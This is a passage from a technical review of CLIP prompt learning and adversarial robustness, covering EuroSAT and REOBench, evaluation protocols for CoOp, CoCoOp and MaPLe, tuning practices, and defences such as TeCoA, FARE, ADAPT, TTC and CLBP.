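As with the aircraft variants, few people would caption a picture "permanent crop" or "herbaceous vegetation". This could explain why undefended CLIP scores below the 98.57% of a network trained on EuroSAT, although that network also learned from thousands of labelled patches.

CLBP and FAP provide a better test. Liu and colleagues report that, with 16 labelled EuroSAT pictures per class and CLIP's encoders still frozen, CLBP's clean accuracy rises to 88.06% and FAP's to 81.70%. Most of the information needed to tell the classes apart must therefore be recoverable from the original CLIP. But both methods also adjust how the image encoder processes a picture, so the gain doesn't come from better class names alone.

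Awkward class names can't cause the collapse by themselves, because they are the same before and after fine-tuning. They could make CLIP more vulnerable to it, by leaving the right class with such a small lead that a modest shift in the image vector changes the answer. Unfamiliar images are the best-supported cause. Loss of detail probably contributes, and poor names may be one reason the damage is so large.

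### How well does EuroSAT represent remote sensing?

EuroSAT covers only a small part of remote sensing, the study of the Earth from satellites and aircraft. All its patches show Europe and come from one satellite. Helber and colleagues chose images with little cloud and removed patches full of snow or ice, but kept those with odd colours caused by the atmosphere. Other datasets have pixels as small as 30 centimetres, which is fine enough for a classifier to tell a church from a school. Many practical systems also have to outline fields or locate vehicles, rather than give one label to a whole patch.

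The disturbances in CLIP papers are unusual for satellite images too. The papers test an attacker who changes every pixel by one brightness level, but the everyday problems are clouds, haze and faulty sensors.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *REOBench*, tested models made for Earth observation against such everyday problems. They used high-resolution optical images and six tasks:

- classifying scenes
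- labelling every pixel by land cover
- detecting objects
- writing captions
- answering questions about a picture
- locating an object from a description

Their twelve corruptions fall into three groups. Cloud, haze and changes in brightness come from the environment. Two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, compression and gaps in the data come from the sensor or the transmission. Rotation, scaling and shifting imitate changes in the sensor's position. The researchers applied each corruption at five strengths and measured the average drop in performance.

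The table shows accuracy on AID, a set of aerial scenes. SatMAE++ and RVSA learned by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures. RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP learned by matching pictures to texts, as CLIP does. All four then had some training on AID, except in the row marked "zero-shot".

| Model | Clean | Average over 12 corruptions | Cloud | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVSA | 84.60% | 55.26% | 77.33% | 23.45% |
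| SatMAE++ | 91.35% | 67.50% | 82.64% | 29.43% |
| RemoteCLIP, zero-shot | 81.10% | 75.48% | 80.64% | 57.02% |
| RemoteCLIP | 95.45% | 90.32% | 93.80% | 74.45% |
| GeoRSCLIP | 97.40% | 91.80% | 96.45% | 71.03% |

The CLIP-type models lose about five or six points on average, while the other two lose 24 and 29. Li and colleagues suggest that matching pictures to texts teaches a model about the content of a scene, which survives noise and blur better than the local detail needed for reconstruction. Motion blur hurts every model here far more than cloud does, so even among natural disturbances, robustness to one is a poor predictor of robustness to another.

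The ranking also depends on the task. When the models had to label every pixel, ScaleMAE, another reconstruction model, scored 60.02 under corruption and RemoteCLIP scored 50.31, where 100 means perfect overlap with the true areas. RemoteCLIP's score fell less, by 6.4 points against 8.9, but it had started 12 points lower. ScaleMAE would therefore be the better choice for mapping land cover in bad conditions.

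REOBench and EuroSAT test almost entirely different things. EuroSAT, as CLIP papers use it, tests adversarial attacks on low-resolution images in one task, while REOBench tests only natural disturbances, on high-resolution images across six tasks. Neither test covers radar or the infrared bands of satellites such as Sentinel-2, so they provide no evidence about systems that depend on those.

More recent work extends the natural disturbances to systems that outline whatever a user names in words. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026) argues for testing them with the same class names and reference labels on clean and corrupted images, so that any change in the score comes from the corruption. It also warns that a prompt chosen because it works on clean images may still find a class through fog or noise, but can't restore fine structures that the fog has hidden and that the model needs to separate neighboring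 regions.

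## How is prompt learning tested on these datasets?

Researchers test ordinary prompt learning without an attacker. They measure how much a trained prompt improves CLIP, then check whether the improvement carries over to classes or kinds of image that were not in the training set. Papers on adversarial prompt tuning adopted most of these procedures, so they matter for adversarial defences too.

### CoOp's learned prompt

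CLIP's text encoder first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector of 512 numbers. The phrase "a photo of a" enters the encoder as four such vectors, and the four that work best need not correspond to any English words. CoOp, short for Context Optimization, searches for better ones. Its prompt has the form

[V]₁ [V]₂ … [V]_M [CLASS]

Each [V] is a trainable vector of 512 numbers, and [CLASS] stands for the ordinary word vectors of the class name. In the standard version, all classes share the same [V] vectors. Zhou and colleagues mostly set M, the number of [V] vectors, to 16, which gives 8,192 trainable numbers.

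The probabilities p come from the same softmax as in zero-shot CLIP, with the trained prompt in place of the hand-written one. The loss is the usual cross-entropy:

L = −Σ ln p(y | x), summed over the training pictures x with labels y

Training lowers L by changing only the [V] vectors. Both encoders, the class-name vectors and the temperature τ stay frozen. The gradient reaches the [V] vectors through the text encoder, so what CLIP learned about language influences their values.

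The trained vectors are hard to interpret. When Zhou and colleagues matched each one to its closest vocabulary entry, a few entries suited the task, such as "enjoyed" for Food-101 and "pretty" for DTD, but most of the others were unrelated words or fragments.

### The four protocols

Papers on prompt learning test their methods in up to four ways:

| Protocol | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
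| Few-shot | 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 per class, all classes | same dataset, all classes |
| Base-to-new | 16 per class, half of the classes | same dataset, each half separately |
| Cross-dataset | 16 per class from ImageNet | the ten other datasets |
| Shifted ImageNet | 16 per class from ImageNet | ImageNetV2, Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R |

These protocols are still in use. *PPOM* (2026) proposes a change to how a trained model processes images, and tests it with the base-to-new and cross-dataset protocols. It applies the change to models already trained with other methods and compares each model's scores with and without it, so random variation in training can't account for the difference.

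### Few-shot gains and the prompts behind them

The original 2021 tests of CoOp used the few-shot protocol and the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. With 16 images per class, CoOp beat the hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets. It gained over 45 points on EuroSAT, over 20 on DTD and 4.77 on ImageNet, but little or nothing on Food-101.

The gain from prompt learning depends on the starting point as well as the method. The supplement to *Self-regulating Prompts*, the paper that introduced the later method PromptSRC, gives accuracies for a stronger version of CLIP, ViT-B/16. The last column shows results for the linear probe, which does not use the class names.

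| Dataset | CoOp, 1 image per class | CoOp, 16 images per class | Linear probe, 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.33% | 71.87% | 67.31% |
| Food-101 | 84.33% | 84.20% | 82.90% |
| Stanford Cars | 67.43% | 83.07% | 80.44% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 21.37% | 43.40% | 45.36% |
| DTD | 50.23% | 69.87% | 69.96% |
| EuroSAT | 54.93% | 84.93% | 87.21% |

CoOp reaches nearly the same accuracy on Food-101 and EuroSAT, but its gain over CLIP is much larger on EuroSAT because the hand-written prompt already worked well on Food-101 but not on EuroSAT. Training on 15 more images of each dish did not change CoOp's accuracy on Food-101.

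The gains therefore differ largely because the hand-written prompts worked better with some datasets' class names than with others. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* that CLIP's creators had tuned these prompts intensively, using all the classes in the test data. Even with this tuning, CLIP could not tell many satellite images apart.

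The linear probe, which doesn't use class names, is slightly ahead of CoOp on Aircraft, DTD and EuroSAT, so the improvement on those datasets must come mainly from the labelled images. Class names still help on ImageNet, where CoOp leads by 4.6 points, and to a lesser extent on Stanford Cars and Food-101.

CoOp's gain is also smaller against a stronger baseline. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, CoOp scores 62.95% on ImageNet, which is 4.77 points above a single hand-written prompt (58.18%) but 2.54 points above a combination of many prompts (60.41%).

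### Base classes and new classes

In the few-shot protocol, CoOp trains on every class in the test, so the results don't reveal whether a prompt works only for those classes. Zhou and colleagues designed the base-to-new protocol in 2022 to test for this. They split each dataset's classes equally into base and new classes, trained on 16 images from each base class, and tested on the base and new classes separately.

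Papers combine the two accuracies, B and N, into their harmonic mean:

H = 2BN / (B + N)

The harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average, and it falls further below it the more the two numbers differ. On Stanford Cars, CoOp scores 78.12% on base classes and 60.40% on new ones:

H = 2 × 78.12 × 60.40 / (78.12 + 60.40) = 68.13

CLIP with a hand-written prompt scores 63.37% and 74.89%, which gives a harmonic mean of 68.65 and an ordinary average of 69.13. CoOp has a slightly higher ordinary average, 69.26, but a lower harmonic mean than CLIP because its two scores are further apart.

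The gap between CoOp and CLIP also depends on how the results are averaged over the 11 datasets. The printed summary takes the harmonic mean of the average base and new accuracies, which gives almost equal scores of 71.66 for CoOp and 71.70 for CLIP. Averaging the harmonic means of the individual datasets instead gives 70.83 for CoOp and 71.59 for CLIP.

On average, CoOp raised CLIP's accuracy on base classes from 69.34% to 82.69% but lowered it on new classes from 74.22% to 63.22%. The comparison has to be with CLIP on the same half, because the halves aren't equally hard. Even without training, CLIP does almost five points better on the new classes. This table gives new-class accuracy for CoOp and two successors, CoCoOp and MaPLe:

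| Dataset | CLIP | CoOp | CoCoOp | MaPLe | MaPLe minus CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.14% | 67.88% | 70.43% | 70.54% | +0.11 |
| Food-101 | 91.22% | 82.26% | 91.29% | 92.05% | +0.76 |
| Stanford Cars | 74.89% | 60.40% | 73.59% | 74.00% | +0.41 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 36.29% | 22.30% | 23.71% | 35.61% | +11.90 |
| DTD | 59.90% | 41.18% | 56.00% | 59.18% | +3.18 |
| EuroSAT | 64.05% | 54.74% | 60.04% | 73.23% | +13.19 |
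| Average of all 11 | 74.22% | 63.22% | 71.69% | 75.14% | +3.45 |

CoOp lost accuracy on new classes in all six datasets. The loss was only 0.3 points on ImageNet, where training on 500 base classes gave the prompt less opportunity to specialise, but nearly 19 points on DTD, which has about two dozen base classes.

Testing the halves separately makes the task easier than in practice, because CLIP never has to choose between a base class and a new one. When Zhou and colleagues also tested both halves together, CoCoOp averaged 69.13%, CoOp 65.55% and CLIP 65.22%.

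#### CoCoOp's image-dependent prompts

CoCoOp, or Conditional CoOp, was the 2022 paper's remedy. It adds a small two-layer network h, the Meta-Net, which takes the vector f of picture x and produces one more vector, π. CoCoOp adds π to every trained prompt vector:

vₘ(x) = vₘ + π, where π = h(f)

Each picture therefore gets its own prompt. Zhou and colleagues argued that this directs training towards describing the individual picture rather than separating one fixed set of classes. This makes the method slower, because the text encoder has to process every class name again for each picture.

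CoCoOp raised average accuracy on new classes from CoOp's 63.22% to 71.69% but lowered accuracy on base classes by about two points. The Meta-Net's extra parameters don't explain the gain. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged CoOp to almost CoCoOp's size by using 60 prompt vectors instead of four, CoOp's accuracy on ImageNet's new classes fell from 67.88% to 65.34%.

But later experiments suggest that image-dependent prompts don't explain most of CoCoOp's gain on new classes either. *MaPLe* (Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) retrained plain CoOp with CoCoOp's training settings, and it reached 70.02% on new classes. This was an improvement of 6.80 points, or 80% of CoCoOp's 8.47-point gain. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) got a similar 69.68% by training CoOp for ten passes through the data. The original CoOp paper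 had allowed up to 200 passes with 16 images per class, so much of CoOp's failure on new classes probably came from training for too long.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced each picture's vector with random noise. They fed the Meta-Net the same noise vector for every picture, in training and in testing, so the prompt no longer depended on the picture. This version did better than CoCoOp on both base and new classes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that CoCoOp generalises because it adapts to each picture.

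#### How much of MaPLe's gain comes from EuroSAT?

CoOp and CoCoOp change only the input to CLIP's text encoder. MaPLe (Multi-modal Prompt Learning) inserts trained vectors into each of the first nine layers of both the text and image encoders. A trained linear map computes the image vectors from the text vectors, so the two sets of vectors adapt together. CLIP's own weights stay frozen.

Khattak and colleagues report that MaPLe beats CoCoOp by 3.45 points on new classes, averaged over 11 datasets. The per-dataset gains add up to 37.93 points, of which EuroSAT contributes 13.19:

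13.19 / 37.93 = 35%

EuroSAT alone accounts for over a third of the average gain, and Aircraft accounts for another 31%. The average gain falls to 2.47 points without EuroSAT and to 1.43 points without either dataset. The median gain is 0.76 points.

On Aircraft, CoCoOp scores 12.6 points lower than CLIP. MaPLe recovers 11.9 of those points, which leaves it slightly below CLIP. On EuroSAT, MaPLe beats CLIP by 9.18 points. This dataset accounts for nearly all of MaPLe's average lead over CLIP on new classes, which is 0.92 points across all 11 datasets but only 0.10 across the other ten.

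EuroSAT's new half has only five classes. If a learned prompt makes CLIP miss one of them almost every time, accuracy drops by about 20 points. Missing one of ImageNet's 500 new classes lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, yet both datasets have the same weight in the average.

Repeated experiments show how unstable the EuroSAT score is. Zhang and colleagues list published results for many methods and, in a separate table, their own reproductions. Two of the methods, KgCoOp and ProGrad, try to keep the learned prompt consistent with what CLIP already knows:

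| Method | EuroSAT new classes, published | EuroSAT new classes, reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| KgCoOp | 64.34% | 57.17% |
| ProGrad | 60.89% | 67.03% |

The two methods swap ranks, possibly because of different training lengths, different random samples, or both. KgCoOp's seven-point difference is enough to move an 11-dataset average by 0.65 points, which is large compared with the improvements that newer papers report. For example, *MSGCoOp* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) claims a gain of 1.10 points over KgCoOp in average harmonic mean.

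Zhang and colleagues' own method, CaPT, shows a pattern similar to MaPLe's. It derives the prompt from the class names instead of the picture, and raises CoOp's average on new classes by 4.24 points. Aircraft and EuroSAT together account for 59% of that gain.

### Transfer from ImageNet

The cross-dataset protocol tests whether a learned prompt works on subjects far from those in its training set. A prompt trained on ImageNet's objects and animals is tested on dishes, textures and satellite images, with only the class names replaced.

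| Dataset | CoOp | CoCoOp | MaPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (source) | 71.51% | 71.02% | 70.72% |
| Food-101 | 85.30% | 86.06% | 86.20% |
| Stanford Cars | 64.51% | 65.32% | 65.57% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 18.47% | 22.94% | 24.74% |
| DTD | 41.92% | 45.73% | 46.49% |
| EuroSAT | 46.39% | 45.37% | 48.06% |
| Average of ten targets | 63.88% | 65.74% | 66.30% |

The ranking of the methods on the source dataset is reversed on the targets, which fits the idea that CoOp specialises most. The differences between methods are much smaller than in the base-to-new protocol. Neither the CoCoOp paper nor the MaPLe paper includes CLIP with hand-written prompts in this comparison, so their tables can't show whether training on ImageNet helped or hurt on the other datasets, and the base-to-new results suggest that either is possible.

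The shifted-ImageNet protocol, in which CoOp's shorter prompt did better than its longer one, uses the same ImageNet training.

Researchers may use different settings for different protocols. *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (2025), an overview of the field, notes that researchers train methods longer for base-to-new tests and more briefly for transfer from ImageNet, to avoid overfitting. Khattak and colleagues trained MaPLe for five passes with vectors in nine layers for base-to-new, but for two passes with vectors in three layers for transfer from ImageNet. A paper's good scores in several protocols may therefore come from differently configured models, none of which has to do well in every protocol.

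### Tuning on data a few-shot learner wouldn't have

Every method has hyper-parameters, settings fixed before training such as the learning rate and the number of training passes. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one that does best on validation images. In a few-shot test, this partly defeats the purpose. With 16 images per class, EuroSAT supplies 160 training images, but CoOp's published split has 5,400 validation images. A method tuned on all of those has used about 35 times as many labels as "16-shot" implies.

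PromptSRC is a well-documented case of settings that vary by dataset. It saves the prompt vectors after each pass through the data and averages them, with weights that follow a bell curve over the training run. Its supplement states that validation images determined the curve's centre μ and variance σ². For few-shot tests, which last 50 passes, there are two versions:

- μ = 30 and σ² = 30 for ImageNet, Food-101, Caltech101, Oxford Pets, SUN397 and UCF101
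- μ = 45 and σ² = 5 for Stanford Cars, FGVC-Aircraft, DTD, EuroSAT and Flowers102

The later, narrower curve relies on prompts from the end of training, which are the most specialised. This makes sense for the second group, where CLIP has more to learn, but someone with only a few labelled images wouldn't know which group a new dataset belongs to.

The supplement doesn't report PromptSRC's scores with the same curve on all eleven datasets. At 16 images per class, PromptSRC leads MaPLe by an average of 0.96 points on the five datasets with the special curve and 1.18 points on the other six, so the special curve is unlikely to be the main reason for the lead.

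#### A stronger linear probe

Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied this problem in adapters, small trained modules that adjust CLIP's image or text vectors after the encoders produce them. They found the best settings for each dataset using its whole test set, then used those settings on the other datasets. Performance fell by up to 21% compared with a simple linear probe.

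They proposed a stricter rule: no validation images, and the same settings for every dataset. They also improved the linear probe. Earlier papers had started its class vectors at random, whereas Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues started them at CLIP's text vectors and kept CLIP's temperature. CLAP, their own method, goes further and penalises class vectors that move far from the text vectors. The averages over 11 datasets, with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, are:

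| Method | 1 image per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.71% | 57.71% |
| Linear probe, random start | 30.42% | 67.54% |
| CoOp | 59.56% | 73.33% |
| Linear probe, started from text vectors | 61.28% | 74.37% |
| CLAP | 62.79% | 74.57% |

CoOp therefore appeared better than the linear probe because the probe was badly initialised. However, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues only partly re-tested prompt learning, because they re-ran the adapters under the strict rule but copied CoOp's numbers from earlier papers. If those numbers benefited from any tuning, CoOp would fall further behind in a strict re-run.

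#### The case for the usual protocol

There are several good arguments for the usual protocol. Much of the prompt-learning literature tunes less than the adapter papers did. Khattak and colleagues fixed MaPLe's settings across all datasets, and PromptSRC uses the same learning rate everywhere and varies its averaging curve by dataset only in few-shot tests. One setting shared by 11 very different datasets can't fit the peculiarities of each. Zhang and colleagues kept CaPT's settings fixed even though they believed the best values varied a lot between datasets, which probably lowered its accuracy somewhat.

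The largest few-shot gains are also far too big to come from tuning. Under the strict rule, most of the adapters Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested still beat zero-shot CLIP by more than ten points at 16 images per class.

Comparing learned prompts with hand-written ones on new classes is arguably unfair to prompt learning. The hand-written prompts were tuned using all classes, including those that CoOp and its successors are not trained on, so a learned prompt does well even if it only matches the hand-written one.

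These arguments support using the protocol to detect large effects. They are much less convincing when two learned prompts differ by a point or less, and most new papers need the protocol to detect differences that small.

### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

Several groups have since tried to do without extra labels. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports that most of the methods it compares use a validation set, or even the test set, to choose their settings. It instead retrieves about 50 other pictures of each class for validation, so that all the scarce labelled images can be used for training.

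Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, tested whether the labelled training images are enough to choose a setting. They studied classifiers that mix each class's text vector t with the average μ of its few image vectors:

p(λ) = λμ + (1 − λ)t

At λ = 0, the classifier is zero-shot CLIP. λ was chosen by leaving out one labelled image at a time and classifying it using the rest. Over ten datasets and five models, the result was within 0.9 points of that from choosing λ on the test set. On Food-101 with four images per class, the best λ was about 0.09, so the best classifier gave 91% of the weight to the dish names.

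With no validation images, CLAP still scored 1.9 points higher on average than the method with λ chosen on the test set. In this family of methods, the choice of classifier therefore matters more than perfect tuning. Li and colleagues did not run CoOp or MaPLe in this comparison, so the results don't establish how much tuning contributes to prompt learning.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-tested prompt learning in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. They object to small numbers of runs as well as to validation sets. When they fine-tuned an image model on one image from each EuroSAT class, the 95% range of its accuracy ran from below 50% to above 80%, depending on which images they drew. With so few images, papers that average three runs can easily get the ranking wrong, though the spread narrows with more images per class.

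Luo and colleagues therefore draw 600 small tasks from each dataset. Choosing settings by leaving out one image at a time didn't work well for them, perhaps because fine-tuning has several settings to choose at once, whereas λ is a single number. They instead train a model with each combination of settings in a grid and average the models' outputs. In a trial on EuroSAT, single combinations scored between 42% and 71%, and the average of their outputs scored about 70%. A method that works only with carefully chosen settings loses accuracy under this procedure, as it would in real use.

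One test suite keeps DTD, EuroSAT and FGVC-Aircraft, replaces ImageNet with ImageNet-Sketch, and drops Food-101 as too easy. The tests covered CoOp, CoCoOp, MaPLe, KgCoOp and ProGrad, among others. Every method designed for CLIP beat the zero-shot model on base classes but did worse than it on new classes.

That contradicts MaPLe's published lead over CLIP on new classes, but only slightly, because the lead is just 0.10 points without EuroSAT. Luo and colleagues also train prompts on less data than the usual 16 images of every base class. They use at most ten images per class, with unequal numbers across classes, and no more than 15 classes per task on most datasets.

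## How are adversarial defences tested on these datasets?

A retrained encoder or learned prompt is fixed once training ends, so an ordinary PGD attack targets the whole defence. A test-time defence adds steps between the image and the prediction, and its score depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about them.

### Retraining the image encoder

TeCoA is standard adversarial training with CLIP's text vectors as targets. Schlarmann and colleagues write its objective as

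min over φ: Σᵢ max −ln p(yᵢ | z), with ‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here φ is the image encoder, xᵢ is a training picture, yᵢ is its label and z is an attacked version of xᵢ. PGD approximates the inner maximum by searching for the z on which CLIP has the highest loss. Training then adjusts φ to lower the loss on this z. PMG-AFT adds two terms that use the original CLIP as a guide.

FARE replaces the label with the vector that the original encoder φ₀ gave the clean picture:

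min over φ: Σᵢ max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(xᵢ)‖², with the same limit on z

The maximum includes the unaltered picture, z = xᵢ, so a low loss means that clean pictures keep their old vectors too. One term therefore serves both clean accuracy and robustness. TeCoA has no such constraint and can even change the length of the image vectors, because cosine similarity ignores length. Changes in length are harmless in zero-shot classification but matter when another model uses the raw vectors.

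The strength of the training attack affects the results as well as the objective. Xing and colleagues trained each method at two budgets and attacked all the models at 4/255. These are their averages over 16 datasets:

| Method | Trained at 1/255: clean / robust | Trained at 4/255: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.25% / 6.51% | 35.57% / 10.03% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30% / 7.03% | 37.58% / 10.70% |
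| FARE | 51.02% / 1.50% | 46.17% / 3.67% |

A larger training budget raised robust accuracy by about half for TeCoA and PMG-AFT and more than doubled it for FARE, but lowered clean accuracy by about five points for each method. The number of attack steps in training also differs between papers. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten, and Xing and colleagues used two.

### Learning a prompt on attacked images

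APT, which Lin Li and colleagues published in 2024, trains prompt vectors as CoOp does, but on adversarial images. It recomputes the attack as the prompt changes, so the images always target the current prompt.

Changing the prompt changes the text vectors but not the vector of an attacked image. If a tiny change to the image can move its vector a long way, a new prompt can't do much about it. This is presumably why Chen and colleagues test APT and ADAPT with a frozen image encoder that TeCoA has already made robust, rather than with the original CLIP. The scores therefore reflect two rounds of adversarial training, one of the encoder on ImageNet and one of the prompt on 16 images per class. In these tests, prompt tuning is used in addition to adversarial fine-tuning, although Chen and colleagues present it as an alternative that takes less compute.

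FAP, by Yiwei Zhou and colleagues (2024), also inserts trained vectors into the image encoder. This lets training change how the model processes an attacked picture, which APT cannot do. Chen and colleagues ran FAP with two vectors in each of the first nine layers of both encoders.

#### Robustness on new classes decays

Chen and colleagues tracked the loss while training prompts on half of Caltech101's classes (the base classes) with a perturbation budget of 4/255. As training went on, the loss on adversarial images fell or stayed level for the base classes but rose for new classes, where the gap between adversarial and clean images also widened. They call this "robust generalization overfitting".

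One proposed explanation for adversarial prompt tuning's poor robustness on new classes is that it learns shortcuts. An artificial dataset with two features illustrates this. The first feature carries the meaning of a class. The second separates the base classes by twice as much, but its relation to the classes is reversed for the new ones. Ordinary adversarial prompt tuning relied on the second feature and had 0% robust accuracy on the new classes.

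ADAPT tries to keep shortcuts out of the prompt by training decoys to absorb them. Let x′ be an attacked picture, t the text vectors from the target prompt, d those from a decoy and h those from the hand-written prompt. The two losses are:

decoy: −ln p_d(y | x′) + α · cos(d, h)

target: −ln p_t(y | x′) + β · ‖t − h‖₁ + λ · cos²(t̄, d̄)

The decoy is trained to classify attacked pictures while pointing away from the hand-written prompt, so it learns whatever helps it classify them without resembling the normal meaning of the class names. The target is trained to classify the same pictures, stay near the hand-written prompt, and keep its average vector t̄ at right angles to the decoy's average d̄. Chen and colleagues use two decoys, update one at random in each round, and discard both after training. ADAPT-M is a version with prompts in both encoders.

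These are the averages over 11 datasets under a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255:

| Method | Base classes: clean / robust | New classes: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, hand-written prompt | 44.51% / 14.62% | 42.16% / 16.14% |
| APT | 58.62% / 27.40% | 30.13% / 10.96% |
| ADAPT | 60.04% / 27.48% | 38.98% / 15.65% |
| FAP | 58.00% / 27.96% | 39.77% / 16.17% |
| ADAPT-M | 56.82% / 28.52% | 41.39% / 17.76% |

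Compared with the same TeCoA encoder using a hand-written prompt, APT nearly doubles robust accuracy on base classes but lowers it on new classes. ADAPT recovers most of that loss, though it remains slightly below TeCoA at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The gap is larger at 1/255, where ADAPT reaches 38.03% and TeCoA 41.64%. Only ADAPT-M and FAP beat the hand-written prompt on new classes at both budgets, and FAP's lead at 4/255 is negligible.

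Training length may be part of the problem. Chen and colleagues trained APT and ADAPT for up to 200 epochs, and FAP and ADAPT-M for ten. Long training caused much of CoOp's drop in accuracy on new classes, and APT is CoOp trained on adversarial images. Training length can't explain ADAPT's lead over APT, since both had the same schedule.

The decoys account for roughly half of ADAPT's lead over APT in robust accuracy on new classes. Without the orthogonality term, ADAPT's robust accuracy on these classes falls from 15.65% to 13.16%, still 2.2 points above APT. Without the term that keeps the prompt near the hand-written one, it falls to 12.54%. Staying close to the original wording therefore helps about as much as the more elaborate decoys.

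Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee. They split an image vector into a meaningful part s and a shortcut part u, which are at right angles, with u no longer than B. Suppose that the right class leads every other by at least γ when the hand-written prompt sees only s. Suppose also that each target vector lies within ε_s of its hand-written counterpart and has a shortcut component no longer than ε_u. Then the right class leads under the target prompt by at least

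γ − 2ε_s − 2B·ε_u

If this is positive, no change in u can alter the predicted class. But the theorem assumes, through γ, that the meaningful part of the vector still favours the right class, which is most of what a defence has to achieve for an attacked image. The result limits the harm from shortcuts, but not from an attack that changes s.

### Changing the picture or prompt at prediction time

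#### TTC's counterattack

TTC detects attacked pictures by their unusual stability under random noise, then applies an attack of its own to them. Xing and colleagues argue that these pictures are stable because PGD has already pushed them along the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive, and random noise hardly points in those directions.

If the vector moves by less than 20% of its length under noise, TTC looks for the change that drives the picture furthest from its current vector:

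maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

TTC takes a few PGD steps and uses a weighted average of the changes, with more weight on later steps. It needs no label, and the hope is that moving away from a wrong answer leads back towards the right one.

| Attack budget | TTC's steps | Robust, 16 datasets | Clean, 16 datasets | Clean, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 2 | 39.17% | 59.75% | 49.39% |
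| 4/255 | 5 | 20.63% | 55.99% | 34.00% |

Undefended CLIP has 2.70% and 0.09% robust accuracy at these budgets and 61.51% clean accuracy, so the gains are large and the average loss of clean accuracy is modest. But Xing and colleagues changed the number of steps to suit the attack, which a real user couldn't do without knowing the attack's strength. They advise using no more than three steps when the strength is unknown. On ImageNet, the five-step version lowers clean accuracy by over 25 points.

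TTC's results also depend heavily on the 20% threshold. At 10%, its robust accuracy at the smaller budget drops to 18.14%, and at 5% to 4.56%. At 40%, it rises to 44.52%, but clean accuracy falls to 47.75%. Xing and colleagues chose the threshold using only clean pictures, which is right because a user has no attacked pictures to tune on.

TTC can also be used with a retrained encoder. It adds only 2.5 points to TeCoA's robust accuracy and 2.1 to PMG-AFT's, but 13.9 to FARE's, which brings FARE to 33.85%. Retrained encoders are less sensitive to small changes in an image, including the changes TTC makes.

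A much simpler defence, which averages CLIP's predictions over nine flipped and cropped views of each picture without any optimisation, comes surprisingly close. Xing and colleagues found that it got 33.28% at 1/255, with slightly better clean accuracy than CLIP's. The result varied by about four points between runs and fell to 7.79% at 4/255. *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that such views help because a typical attacker optimises the pixel changes for the original picture, and after a crop or flip they no longer line up with the pixels they were made for.

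#### R-TPT's agreement between views

Several test-time defences build on this mismatch. They descend from test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which was not designed as a defence. TPT makes N altered views of a picture, keeps the ones with the most confident predictions, and adjusts the prompt to make their average prediction p̄ more confident. Its measure of confidence is entropy, H, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The entropy of an average has two parts:

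H(p̄) = (1/N) Σ H(pₙ) + (1/N) Σ KL(pₙ ‖ p̄)

The entropy of the average prediction across several views of an image has two parts. The first is the average entropy of the separate views' predictions, and the second measures how much those predictions differ from their average. Lowering the second part forces the views to agree, which is bad if an attack has corrupted some of them. R-TPT, by Lijun Sheng and colleagues (2025), minimises only the first part. When it combines the predictions, it gives more weight to views that resemble the others.

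Liu and colleagues report averages over eight datasets for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, with attack perturbations limited to 4/255. TPT has a robust accuracy of 0.0%, compared with 39.9% for R-TPT. R-TPT also has almost the same clean accuracy as CLIP and needs no training images.

Zhu and colleagues extend the idea in RITA by comparing the whole set of views with a set of four prompts per class, instead of averaging the views. The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the closest overall match between two sets of points. RITA also stores confident views from earlier test pictures and compares new pictures with them. This complicates the test conditions, because the answer for one picture can depend on which pictures came before it. An attacker who controls some of the earlier pictures might be able to exploit that.

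#### CLBP's trained adapters

CLBP combines training with the use of multiple views of each image. A small network takes the text vectors for the class names and produces extra inputs for the image encoder. A second network uses the resulting image vector to adjust the prompt for that image. This cycle runs once by default. CLBP repeats it for each of 32 views and weights each view by its similarity to the four views most like it. Training uses attacked images and adds two terms to the usual loss. One increases the margin between the correct class and the others, and the second keeps predictions on attacked images close to those on clean ones.

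Liu and colleagues prove that the loop is stable. If q is the factor by which one round shrinks differences between image vectors, and L is how far a pixel change can move the image vector with the text side held fixed, then an attack δ moves the final vector by at most

L · ‖δ‖ / (1 − q)

The measured value of q is about 0.0001, so repeating the loop hardly amplifies an attack. But the bound loosens as L grows, and CLIP is vulnerable because its L is large.

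CLBP reaches 52.77% after training on ImageNet. When trained on 16 images per class of each of 11 datasets, it averages 65.08% robust accuracy over those datasets at a perturbation size of 1/255. FAP, the best of the other adversarial prompt-tuning methods in the 11-dataset comparison, averages 34.61%.

### Different attackers in one table

The tests behind these averages differ in almost every respect:

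| Defence | Training data | Attack in the test | Budget | DTD test images | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA and FARE (Schlarmann and colleagues) | ImageNet | two 100-step attacks from AutoAttack | 2/255 and 4/255 | 1,000 | the whole model |
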